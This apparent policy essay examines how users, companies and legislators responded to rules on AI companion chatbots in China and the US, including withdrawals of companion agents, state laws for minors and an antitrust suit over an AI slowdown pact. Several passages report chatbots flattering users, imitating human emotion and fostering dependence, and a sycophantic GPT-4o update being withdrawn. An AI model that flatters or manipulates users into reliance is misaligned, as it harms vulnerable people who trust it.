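Some of the requirements the agencies dropped would have been expensive. For example, a large app would have needed trained staff on call at all hours to take over conversations with suicidal users. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* predicted that turning the draft into working safeguards would be extremely difficult. Some companies also warned that rigid rules would impede innovation, according to ChinaTechNews' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026). Such objections may have influenced the final text, but comparing the two versions cannot show whose comments mattered.

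This was only a partial dilution on the scale of outcomes, because the rules on minors, copying and fines became stricter. Users had little chance to influence the outcome. Doubao told them only in July, more than five months after the comment period had closed, that they would lose their companions.

### Which companies withdrew

Three large general chatbots removed their agents. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compiles the arrangements from company notices and press reports.

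| Chatbot | Removal of agents | Notice | Access to old conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 30 June | Unclear | No longer displayed after removal |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 15 July | 12 days | Until 15 October |
| Qianwen, also called Qwen (Alibaba) | Announced for 10 July (user-made agents) and 15 July (all agents) | 6 and 11 days | None after removal |

In a notice sent on the evening of 3 July, Doubao cited "product function adjustments" as the reason and did not mention the rules (Chen, 2026, *Are we human?*). *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) nonetheless links the shutdowns to the new rules.

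Apps made mainly for companionship kept operating. Maoxiang, which also belongs to ByteDance, blocked conversations for users in its minor mode and introduced the two-hour reminders. Xingye asked minors for a guardian's details, offered them fewer characters and restricted their access between 10 pm and 6 am. After the rules took effect, several apps reported many new users arriving from Doubao and Qianwen and began checking identities, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*.

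Doubao's notice pointed users to Maoxiang, but IT之家's *豆包智能体将于7月15日下线，官方建议提前完成备份* (2026) shows that the notice said only that they could create new agents there. It did not promise to transfer their old ones, and the two apps' servers are not connected.

### Why they removed more than the rules required

The Measures did not require any company to remove user-made characters. One article requires a company to restrict or stop a service if it finds a major safety risk there, but there is no evidence that this requirement prompted the withdrawals.

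The fines are too small to explain why Doubao and Qianwen removed their agent features. Even if a user suffers harm to life or health, the maximum fine under the Measures themselves is 200,000 yuan, roughly $30,000. Regulators can also suspend new registrations or order a company to stop offering a service, a much more serious threat to an app with hundreds of millions of users. Regulators had briefed the platforms on the rules beforehand, according to *豆包、千问双双砍掉智能体功能，7月15日同步下线* (杨, 2026).

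A company with a general chatbot could reduce this risk by removing the chatbot's agents and arguing that what remained was an ordinary assistant. If the company kept the agents, it would have to identify minors, watch for signs of dependence and contact relatives in an emergency. A company with a specialist companion app didn't have this choice, because the app's characters were nearly all it had to sell.

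Vague wording probably made companies more cautious. The legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the Measures for unclear definitions and for not specifying clearly who must comply. A company that cannot tell how much warmth is excessive is safer removing the whole feature than trying to find the limit.

ByteDance may also have had a commercial reason, since some users suspected it wanted to move them from Doubao's free agents to a product that made money. The study by Yuan and colleagues could not establish any company's motives.

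Luka had also gone further than its regulator required when it removed a feature worldwide after an Italian order. In both cases users lost more than the regulator had demanded, so they had grounds to blame either the company or the regulator.

The withdrawals also left part of the problem unsolved, because people can still confide in Doubao's ordinary assistant, and reliance often begins with that kind of general use.

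### How the researchers studied users' reactions

Yuan and colleagues studied posts on RedNote, a Chinese social network popular with young people in cities, from 10 April to 10 August 2026. They paired each of five search terms about the shutdown with each of eleven about companions, and excluded videos. An AI model judged 1,556 of the remaining 4,035 posts relevant. When the researchers checked the model on 200 posts they had labelled themselves, it had missed 6 of the 80 relevant ones.

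They drew 120 of the 1,556 posts at random, with quotas to ensure a range of dates, lengths and numbers of comments. By the time they collected the discussions, 31 posts had disappeared, including 14 of the 34 written after the shutdown. Users may have deleted them, or RedNote may have taken them down. The final sample was 89 posts with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies.

This method shows the kinds of things people said, but not how common any view was. The quotas favoured variety, the posts came from a single site, and some commenters may never have had an AI companion. The researchers also paraphrased every comment to protect people's privacy.

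### Whom users blamed and what they wanted

Users disagreed about who was responsible. Some blamed the regulations, and one compared the companies to students given too little time to finish an exam. Others thought ByteDance preferred business customers because they were more profitable.

One post argued that if the rules explained Doubao's withdrawal, they should also have affected more permissive companion apps. The poster took Maoxiang's continued operation as a sign that ByteDance was steering customers there, and called for a boycott. A commenter replied that Maoxiang had its own safeguards and was built for role-play. Comparing the apps made Doubao's decision easier to challenge, because users could see that another company, or even ByteDance itself, had found a way to continue.

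Criticising a company may also be safer in China than criticising the government. The posts could therefore understate how much users blamed the regulators.

Many of the proposals that Yuan and colleagues describe allowed for some regulation. Users suggested stronger protection for minors, more choice for adults, time reminders and longer notice. One commenter would have accepted identity checks or a reasonable fee if existing relationships could continue. The study does not report how many people agreed with these proposals.

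A woman who had modelled a Doubao agent on her former boyfriend told Sixth Tone that she would be "very willing to pay" if the feature returned. She and the agent had exchanged more than 35,000 messages. But the article also describes her use as an addiction that made her cling to the past, so her willingness to pay is poor evidence that the companion was good for her.

Objections to the shutdown still deserve weight. Some users argued that people turn to AI because they have no other emotional support, so removing it leaves them with even less. 董 and 汪 want the rules to consider users' mental condition as well as their age. This would help identify at-risk adults, whom an age limit misses, but companies would need sensitive information about users.

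### Mutual aid, boycotts and quarrels

Users helped strangers save their companions by sharing export tools, tutorials and technical advice, and set up groups to preserve accounts and records. They also circulated complaint templates and hashtags, organised boycotts, and complained to consumer-protection and telecommunications authorities. In complaints to institutions, they described the loss as a breach of consumer rights or an improper disposal of their digital assets. GPT-4o's defenders had also turned to consumer law, which lets people complain without asking an official to approve of the relationship.

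The campaigners soon quarrelled over tactics. Some Doubao users wanted to flood Maoxiang with bad reviews to pressure ByteDance. Maoxiang users objected that this would endanger companions that had nothing to do with Doubao's decision. Some people called users who moved to Maoxiang traitors, while others defended them or apologised for the insult.

Some users also argued for keeping quiet. One opposed reporting a service to the authorities, and another feared that outside scrutiny could threaten everyone's access.

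These quarrels suggest that companion users are hard to unite as a constituency. Each user wants to save a particular character, often on a particular app, and may see a campaign for someone else's companion as a threat. Pensioners are easier to unite because they all draw the same benefit, so protecting it for one protects it for the rest.

### Users without a vote

The protests had no visible effect on the rules or the withdrawals. When Sixth Tone published its article on 2 September 2026, Doubao's agents were still unavailable and there was no sign that the government had relaxed the Measures. Doubao's original notice had already included the three-month period for saving conversations, so the period was not a concession.

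China's political system is an obvious explanation for why users did not block the rules. They could not vote out the officials responsible, and the government restricts independent organisations and public criticism. The government began enforcing the rules only 200 days after publishing the draft.

But protesters in democracies have lost too, including Australian gun owners, who could vote and march, and GPT-4o's users, who could organise freely. The Chinese users also lacked a company willing to fight for them. ByteDance and Alibaba had little reason to defy a regulator over a feature they could do without, and ByteDance could keep some of its customers on Maoxiang. The Chinese case differs from the others in too many ways to show how much the lack of a vote mattered by itself.

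The reaction in China shows that people can begin acting like a constituency without elections. Within weeks, users shared information and made demands of companies and public bodies, even though they disagreed about targets and tactics. But they had no way to penalize a refusal. A boycott might hurt a company that depends on subscriptions, but Doubao's agents were free, and it had already closed the feature that boycotters were threatening to leave.

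A government that can ignore a constituency may correct a dangerous product quickly, but it can also keep a bad rule longer because the people harmed by the rule have few ways to force a review. Saccharin's users were right about the risk, and Congress listened to them partly because they could vote. Some Chinese users may have been right that a shutdown harmed them more than their AI companion did, but officials had less reason than Congress to find out whether they were.

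### Moving a companion, or running one at home

Users who moved to Maoxiang or Xingye were still covered by the rules, including the reminders and limits for minors. Others tried to rebuild a companion through a company's API. The company still controls the model and can withdraw it, but the user writes the instructions that create the character.

A third option was to run a model on their own computer. The Measures apply to services offered to the public, so someone who runs a model only for themselves probably falls outside them. In that case, nobody else would have to check their age, remind them how long they had been using it, or contact a relative if they threatened suicide.

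The necessary models are easy to obtain. Alibaba removed the agents from Qianwen, but it publishes models anyone can download. Yuan and colleagues ran one on their institution's computers to sort the RedNote posts.

Running a convincing companion is harder. One commenter who was advised to rebuild their companion locally replied that they had no computer. Another got a local companion working but found that it rarely started conversations and that recreating its familiar emotional manner took a lot of work. The study does not estimate how many people tried or how many succeeded.

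Transferring a complete chat history to a new model may not bring a companion back. *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (Fu, 2026) describes a 24-year-old woman who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years. If her new model could read 70,000 words at a time, it would see a tenth of the history at once, and software would have to find the right passages whenever she mentioned an old event. The new model might also respond differently to the same instructions. One RedNote user said the result felt like losing their lover a second time, much as Replika's users had felt that an altered companion was no longer the same individual. Another user found that their companion could still talk naturally and recall details after a move.

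These obstacles kept some people within the regulated market, but they probably affect casual users most. People willing to buy equipment and spend weeks rebuilding a companion are likely to be the most attached, so a strict rule could push some of the people at greatest risk onto systems its safeguards don't cover. Those who left would also be less likely to campaign against the rule. Cheaper hardware would strengthen both effects.

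A regulator could reduce the incentive to leave by letting adults keep safer companions on supervised services. The Measures roughly permit this, but the large chatbots' withdrawals left fewer such services.

### Notice and export as remedies

The duties to give notice and let people copy their chats address a loss that safety rules otherwise don't cover. Yuan and colleagues recommend going further, with complete exports, clear explanations of what will be lost in a transfer, and optional farewells. They present these measures as ideas to test, and nobody has yet shown that the measures reduce distress.

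The Measures set no minimum notice period and no format for copied data, so a company could give a few days' warning and provide text that another service cannot easily use. Doubao's notice suggested exporting conversations as text, but one RedNote user wrote that the export option was unavailable. The researchers did not test the export option.

New conversations on Doubao ended on 15 July, but people could read and save old ones for another three months. This arrangement avoided the main drawback of long notice, which is that it keeps a faulty companion running. A regulator could require the same after an urgent withdrawal. Users would still lose their companion, but they would have more than a few days to choose what to save while they were grieving.

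An exported file that preserves someone's memories can also help them rebuild the companion elsewhere, including any tendency to reinforce their delusions. Withholding the file from everyone would be harsh, since many people would want it only as a keepsake. A company could instead give all users their conversations and leave out the character's instructions when it had good evidence that the instructions were harmful. But someone determined to rebuild the character could probably infer much of it from the conversations.

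The timing of the Chinese rules left a simpler gap. The duties on notice and copying took effect on 15 July, the same day as the restrictions, but Tencent had removed Yuanbao's agents two weeks earlier, before either duty applied. Regulators elsewhere could avoid this by making the duties to existing users take effect several months before the restrictions that might prompt a company to withdraw.

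## American chatbot laws since 2025 and the line drawn at age 18

American users of AI companions can vote, lobby and sue, so they have far more ways to resist regulation than Chinese users do. State legislatures began passing rules for companions in 2025, while use was still growing, and the rules spread quickly. The visible resistance came from technology companies, trade groups and a civil-liberties organisation. But most of the strictest rules apply only to users under 18, so legislators have hardly tested how adults would react to losing a companion.

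### How California's first law shrank

New York passed the first state chatbot law in 2025. It requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's technology commission. California followed with SB 243, a bill by Democratic state senator Steve Padilla. Legislators substantially weakened the bill before passing it, as a comparison of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) with the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 243* (2025) shows.

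| Subject | July 2025 version | September 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable rewards and encouraging more use | Companies must take reasonable steps to prevent both | No rule |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | For every user, at the start and every three hours | For users who might mistake it for a person; every three hours for known minors |
| Independent audits | Regular, with a public summary | None |
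| Sexually explicit images | No rule | Reasonable measures to keep them from known minors |
| Suicidal thoughts | Companies must have a protocol | Companies must have a protocol |

The rule on rewards and use would have covered tactics such as sending an inactive user the message "I miss you". It addressed emotional reliance more directly than any other part of the bill, and it would have protected adults as well as children.

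TechNet, a technology trade group, and its allies called the audits costly and the definition of a companion too broad. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, argued that the rule on rewards and use restricted speech and that chatbot addiction was not clearly serious enough to justify limiting all users, "especially adults". JCOTS attributes several of the changes, including exemptions for smart speakers and video games, to requests from industry. It is unclear whose objection led to the removal of the rule on rewards and use.

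Of the five groups that had registered their support for the bill by July, including California's paediatricians, only one was still on the list in September. James Steyer, who runs the child-safety group Common Sense Media, called the result "basically a Nothing Burger", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*. The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 1, in a form that counts as dilution on the scale of outcomes.

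No group of companion users registered support for or opposition to the bill. The opponents were four business groups and the EFF, while the supporters in September included psychiatrists and the National AI Youth Council. The lists name only organisations, so individual users may still have written letters. GPT-4o's users had shown a month earlier that they could organise within days, but they had little reason to fight a bill that did not affect their model.

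### The veto of a stricter bill

A second California bill, AB 1064, by Democratic Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, went much further for children. It would have stopped companies from offering under-18s a companion chatbot unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms. The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) lists these harms, which include encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, erotic conversation, and "excessive sycophancy", defined as putting validation of the user's beliefs or desires ahead of accuracy or the child's safety.

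A company would have found this standard very hard to meet. If a chatbot encouraged disordered eating in only 1 of every 100,000 conversations with children, a million such conversations a day would produce ten cases a day, which the company could foresee. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that led the opposition, concluded that companies would shut out everyone under 18.

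Opponents also asked how a chatbot should answer a seven-year-old who asks whether Santa is real, or a child who asks whether a sick parent will die. According to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), critics thought the bill would make companies and regulators decide what is factual. The word "excessive" would probably have protected a kind answer about Santa, but a company facing lawsuits might not have wanted to rely on it. As these examples show, sycophancy is difficult to prohibit by law, even when nearly everyone agrees that the worst cases are harmful.

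Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. He wrote that its restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots, and that teenagers needed to learn to use AI safely. Both chambers had passed the bill with more than the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, but California's legislature had not overridden a governor in more than four decades.

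Newsom's reason closely matched the industry's argument. According to ArcaMax, Meta opposed the bill and California's attorney general urged Newsom to sign it. The Los Angeles Times' *State rejects AI safety laws as firms threaten exit* (2025) describes social media ads in which TechNet and others urged the public to ask for a veto. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blames a multimillion-dollar campaign for the veto. The campaign may have swayed Newsom, but he could also have reached the same view by reading the bill, because its wording made a ban likely.

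The industry said little about companionship. CCIA's coalition warned instead that students would lose tutors, translation tools and productivity assistants.

### Twelve states, then California again

By September 2026, twelve states had laws on AI companions. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that the laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. The other nine, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, take effect in 2027.

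All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a protocol for suicidal users, whatever their age. Ten add duties for minors, such as blocking sexual content, limiting features that prolong use, and preventing emotional manipulation. Connecticut forbids companies from offering minors a chatbot that is foreseeably capable of listed harms, much as AB 1064 would have done in California if Newsom had not vetoed it.

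Virginia's legislature sent two chatbot bills to the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science for study instead of passing them. The study credits people from eight organisations with providing background, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a video game trade association and Mothers Against Media Addiction, but none of the eight represents users of AI companions.

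On 10 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, a California law named after Adam Raine and co-written by Bauer-Kahan. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes time limits for minors, built-in mental health resources and a duty to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Legislation that Newsom signed that month also requires companies to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and undergo an independent audit, a requirement that had been dropped from SB 243 a year earlier.

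OpenAI supported SB 1119, saying that it combined strong protections with "continued access to useful AI tools". A company can accept time limits more easily than a standard it cannot meet. Together, the veto and the later law delayed regulation by eleven months and partly weakened it. Industry was probably more responsible for that than users were.

The duty to alert parents could lead teenagers to stop telling chatbots about suicidal thoughts, particularly if their parents are part of the problem. The alerts might also save some children by warning their parents in time. Nobody has yet shown which effect is larger.

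### New York's twelve banned features

On 28 October 2026 New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B, which prohibits a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" in conversations with under-18s from 1 January 2027. According to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, a chatbot may not suggest to children that it is a real person with emotions or opinions, or that it has an actual relationship with them. The law also bans messages that use flattery, contain sexually explicit material, or encourage secrecy or unhealthy behaviour. Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, also reports a ban on unprompted emotional questions.

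This would remove much of what makes a chatbot a companion. China's rules bar minors from having virtual partners and relatives, and New York's also bar chatbots that claim to be a minor's friend. The ban on flattery nearly outlaws sycophancy toward children, though companies will have to work out where encouragement ends. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, told Levy that several of the categories are broadly worded or undefined.

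In news coverage of the signing, a child-safety group and a teachers' union praised the law, and no companion user spoke for or against it.

### Suits and federal bills

State attorneys general have also turned to lawsuits. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their main claim is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The attorneys general cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to make them dependent. OpenAI says it has strong protections suited to users' ages.

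These suits could eventually change adults' chatbots too, because a misleading safety claim can deceive a buyer of any age. They also don't require a legislative vote. A judge who orders a company to change its model faces less pressure from users than a senator does, though many attorneys general must win elections.

Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026. JCOTS lists four bills:

- **The GUARD Act** would bar minors from AI companions and require age checks for companion accounts. Its sponsors include the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal.
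- **The KIDS Act** would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human and to give minors crisis resources and break reminders. The House had passed it.
- **The SAFE BOTs Act** contains similar duties but would stop states from passing laws on the same matters.
- **The CHATBOT Act** would prohibit advertising that implies a chatbot has a professional licence.

A law like the SAFE BOTs Act could weaken state rules more than any user protest has, and still count as child protection.

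### Character.AI shuts out its younger users

Character.AI restricted minors' access to its chatbots before most of the laws took effect. In October 2025, facing lawsuits from bereaved families, the company announced that it would end open-ended conversations with its characters for users under 18. It first limited these conversations to two hours a day, then began removing the feature in late November. Minors could still use other parts of the app, such as tools for making stories and videos.

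Character.AI's earlier success had depended heavily on conversation. Public Citizen's *Counterfeit Companionship* cites 20 million monthly users and average daily use as high as 93 minutes. But Character.AI said that minors were less than a tenth of its users, and many of them used the free version. Luka and OpenAI had taken only weeks to restore what paying adults wanted. The teenagers who complained about Character.AI couldn't vote and had little money to withhold, and the company went ahead as planned.

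The change did not end its legal trouble. Kentucky sued two months later, alleging that the app's design hooked minors.

### Parents as a rival constituency

Parents of children who died have been the most visible constituency in these disputes. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of attachment to a Character.AI character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, held a press conference with Senator Padilla to support SB 243 and testified at several hearings, according to his office. Public Citizen counts eleven suicides that people have attributed to AI companions or similar products.

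Eleven deaths among many millions of users cannot show how dangerous companions are overall, and other causes may have contributed to each. In politics, however, a parent who can describe a child's last conversation makes a hidden danger visible. Some of the victims are known by name, and their families have lawyers, public sympathy and the support of Common Sense Media, an established organisation.

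Teenagers stood to lose most from the rules. In a Common Sense Media survey, 72 percent of 13- to 17-year-olds had used an AI companion. They cannot vote, and they may not want their parents to know what they talk about. In another survey, two thirds of parents had "no idea" how their children used AI. A politician who restricts teenagers' access to companions therefore risks little, and may win the support of parents who are worried because they don't know what their children are doing with it.

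Both parties have supported chatbot laws. Twelve Assembly members, all Republicans, opposed California's AB 1064 on the first vote, and three of them supported the final version. Republican-led Idaho, Iowa, Georgia and Nebraska passed laws on AI companions, as did Democratic New York and California. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October are Republicans. Neither party has yet defended people's attachment to chatbots as one did their attachment to guns.

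### Why the line is at 18

No users' group appeared in the lobbying over the California bills, which gives little sign that adult users had the political strength to block restrictions on themselves. Legislators might still have spared adults to avoid provoking them, but such a decision would leave little trace, and there is direct evidence for several other explanations.

Federal policy is one reason for the focus on minors. A White House order discouraged states from passing onerous AI laws but exempted "child safety protections", and JCOTS found that several states focused on minors because of the exemption. This gave legislators who wanted to regulate companions a good reason to write bills about children.

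Free-speech law also favored limiting the rules to minors. If a court treats a chatbot's words as protected speech, a rule based on their content must usually pass strict scrutiny, which means the government needs a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. Protecting children is easier to present as compelling than protecting adults from a relationship they chose. The EFF used this argument against SB 243's original rule, which covered all users.

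Legislators also seem to have worried less about adults than about minors, even though the evidence does not support ignoring adults. JCOTS found documented emotional harm in both groups and only limited research on minors. It recommends that companies give everyone a default model that flatters less, does not imitate human feelings and does not engage in romance. Adults with an account could choose a more intimate one. This would protect people who come to rely on a chatbot without meaning to. Those already attached would probably change the setting back, so the proposal shares the main weakness of exempting existing users.

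Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, argue that companion chatbots are not yet fully entrenched, which leaves a narrow window for regulation. They want companies to owe users a general duty of care. ITIF, a think tank opposed to heavy regulation, objects in *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* that companies may respond to a vague duty by restricting everyone. The speed of the new laws supports the claim that the window is open for minors, but it is much weaker evidence about adults, whose companions the laws mostly leave unchanged.

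The age line may also affect future constituencies. Someone who first uses a companion at 18 has had fewer years to become dependent on it. But a teenager's protection ends all at once at 18, and the model they can then use can be as sycophantic as before.

### Age checks bring adults into it

To treat minors differently, a company has to find out which users are minors. SB 243 largely avoided this requirement by applying its rules for minors only when a company knows a user's age. Colorado requires companies to use "commercially reasonable" methods of estimating age, and Georgia does so in some cases. New York requires companies to verify age and to offer at least one method that does not depend solely on a government ID.

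Age estimates will misclassify many adults. Suppose an app has a million users, a tenth of them minors, and its software classifies 95 percent of each group correctly. The app would restrict 95,000 minors and miss 5,000, but it would also restrict 45,000 adults. Those adults, almost a third of all restricted users, would have to prove their age to get their companions back.

TechNet's coalition called age verification intrusive and costly, and ITIF points out that children can evade it by using their parents' details or software that hides their location. Age checks could affect adult users of companions more than adult users of most other products, because someone who keeps a chatbot relationship secret may strongly object to linking it to their face or passport. If adults ever revolt against child-safety rules, age checks are a likely cause.

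The Supreme Court has made age checks easier to defend where sexual material is involved. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify users' ages and treated the burden on adults as incidental. It is less clear that the same reasoning covers a chatbot that offers only friendship.

### Whether a chatbot's words are speech

Companies have begun to claim free-speech protection for chatbots. When Garcia sued Character.AI, the company argued that its chatbots' output was speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, saying that she was not prepared to "hold that an [LLM] output is speech", according to American Action Forum's *AI Companions*. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

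The ruling was a preliminary decision by one trial judge and did not establish that chatbot output lacks protection. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a higher court could decide. The judge also allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. A company can therefore argue on behalf of its users in court without mobilizing them.

Minors have that right too. Trade groups opposing AB 1064 cited *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the 2011 case in which the Supreme Court struck down California's limits on selling violent video games to children (CCIA, *Floor Alert*, 2025). The precedent could threaten some of the new laws, particularly New York's ban on flattery. Rules about design, such as time limits or break reminders, may be easier to defend than rules about what a chatbot says. In August 2026, JCOTS thought it was too early to tell whether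 companies would challenge the state laws on these grounds.

### Recalls instead of bans

Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall University, has proposed recalls as an alternative to bans. In an ordinary recall, a maker repairs or withdraws a product once a defect is found, and safe versions stay on sale. A chatbot recall would target the defect and need not depend on the user's age. OpenAI's withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 was, in effect, a voluntary recall.

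To recall a companion model, a regulator would have to show that it was defective. That is simple with a faulty brake, but harder when the same warm reply comforts one user and feeds another's delusion. The repair is also less satisfying, because a driver gets the same car back with a new part, while a companion's user may feel that the companion has become someone else. A recall a year after release would be hardest on the most attached adults, so regulators would need to test models early and act quickly.

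New York's law already allows for something similar. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation and can include shutting down a chatbot and destroying AI models trained on unlawfully collected data. If the attorney general used those powers against a popular general assistant, adults would also lose their companions, even though the law was written for children.

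## Economic reliance: subscribers, businesses, workers and investors

Four Americans who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026 in a federal court in northern California, accusing the companies of illegally agreeing to slow the development of AI. They object that new models may improve too slowly, whereas the users who protested over Replika, GPT-4o and Doubao wanted an old companion back. The plaintiffs want to represent all paying US subscribers to the four companies' chatbots, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

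The companies had described the slowdown as a safety measure, so Buist v. Anthropic is an early sign of how people with money at stake may respond to such measures.

### A slowdown proposed in public

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic suggested leading companies find a coordinated way to pause development if the risks grew. In July, employees of several companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI had by then paused its own training after a security breach, and that Altman thought companies might have to slow down to give society time to adapt.

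On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. According to the plaintiffs' account in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026), Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour, Altman agreed and committed OpenAI to the first step of the plan, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward.

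Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations between companies. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had by then spent several weeks working together. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs treat this sequence as proof that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. The plaintiffs have no internal documents and rely on executives' public statements and press reports.

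The suit's only claim is under the section of the Sherman Act that prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. The plaintiffs must therefore show that the companies made commitments to one another. When Altman wrote "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", he may have been accepting an offer or just sharing an opinion. The evidence against SpaceXAI looks weakest, because it consists largely of Musk's reply. The companies could also argue that they were mostly asking for government action, which antitrust law generally lets competitors do together.

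If a court does find an agreement, the companies' safety motive may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society had argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to weigh that argument against the harm to competition.

### Paying the same for less

These subscribers pay the same as before, whereas victims of price-fixing can usually point to a price increase. The subscribers argue that part of what they bought was steady improvements, so they get less for their money if the improvements slow down. In their complaint, they call the difference a "quality-adjusted overcharge".

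Suppose a $20 monthly subscription would be worth $26 a month to its user next year under competition, but only $24 under the slowdown. The user loses $2 a month, or $24 over the year. Courts triple the damages in antitrust cases, so the companies would owe $72 to that user and $720 million to ten million such users. The $26 is hard to estimate because nobody can observe the models the companies would otherwise have released.

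The plaintiffs concede that subscribers have not yet felt any effect, because a model takes months to develop. They want the court to stop the agreement, which they argue has already changed the companies' plans. Levine reports that by 3 October none of the companies had responded and no judge had approved the case as a class action. The companies' responses were due in mid-October, and the first case conference is due on 23 December.

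### Four plaintiffs or a constituency

A class action can start with one willing customer. If a judge approves the class, other subscribers usually belong to it unless they opt out, so a class of millions would not show that millions of people objected to the slowdown. The lawyers also have their own reason to sue, because they could collect large fees from a settlement. The petition to save GPT-4o is much better evidence of a constituency.

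The plaintiffs do not oppose safety rules either. *Chatbot subscribers accuse AI giants of antitrust law breach* (So, 2026) reports that they support each company's right to slow down independently for safety reasons. They also accept that companies may ask for regulation or an exemption from antitrust law. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if companies controlled safety through private agreements. Rowley has an interest in making his clients sound responsible, but their lawsuit would leave Congress free to order the slowdown that the companies had discussed.

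Other subscribers have sued over value for money. In *Bryant et al v Microsoft Corporation*, filed in October 2025, ChatGPT users claimed that Microsoft had inflated ChatGPT's price by restricting OpenAI's supply of computing power. Claude users have accused Anthropic of misleading them about how much use its top subscriptions allow, and a judge has let part of that case proceed, according to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*. These are ordinary consumer disputes, and unlike the defenders of GPT-4o, the plaintiffs might be happy with a competitor's chatbot.

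A lawsuit can block a safety measure even if no constituency supports the suit. Four plaintiffs can obtain a court order against the companies, and the threat of triple damages may make executives stop talking to one another before any judge rules.

Most of the political opposition to the companies' plan has also come from people who do not depend on AI. Companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to protect the companies' dominance, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. Senator Josh Hawley, a sponsor of the GUARD Act on AI companions, objects to the companies' power and said there was "no world" in which he would grant the exemption.

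This suspicion is reasonable because industries have often used safety as an excuse for limiting competition, as one expert points out in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of the antitrust experts the Chamber consulted opposed an exemption. Many of them thought regulators should instead tell companies which kinds of cooperation are allowed, which would remove some of the legal risk without giving up the protection that antitrust law provides.

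Amodei has since put more weight on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes principles for an AI law and lists steps that Anthropic has taken by itself. The plaintiffs have said they accept both legislation and unilateral steps.

### How an industry outgrows its regulators

The companies themselves may be a greater obstacle to later safety rules than the customers who brought the lawsuit. Callander's *Regulating AI* (2025) describes regulation as a race between policymakers and a growing industry. Policymakers often cannot tell what harm a technology will do until many people use it, but wider use also makes the industry larger and more politically powerful. By the time policymakers know which rule they want, the industry may be strong enough to stop it.

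According to Callander, an industry's power depends on how many votes it can deliver, either directly or by paying for campaigns that win them. This depends on four things:

- **Numbers:** how many voters work in the industry or in the businesses that supply it and buy from it.
- **Message:** how much sympathy the public has for it.
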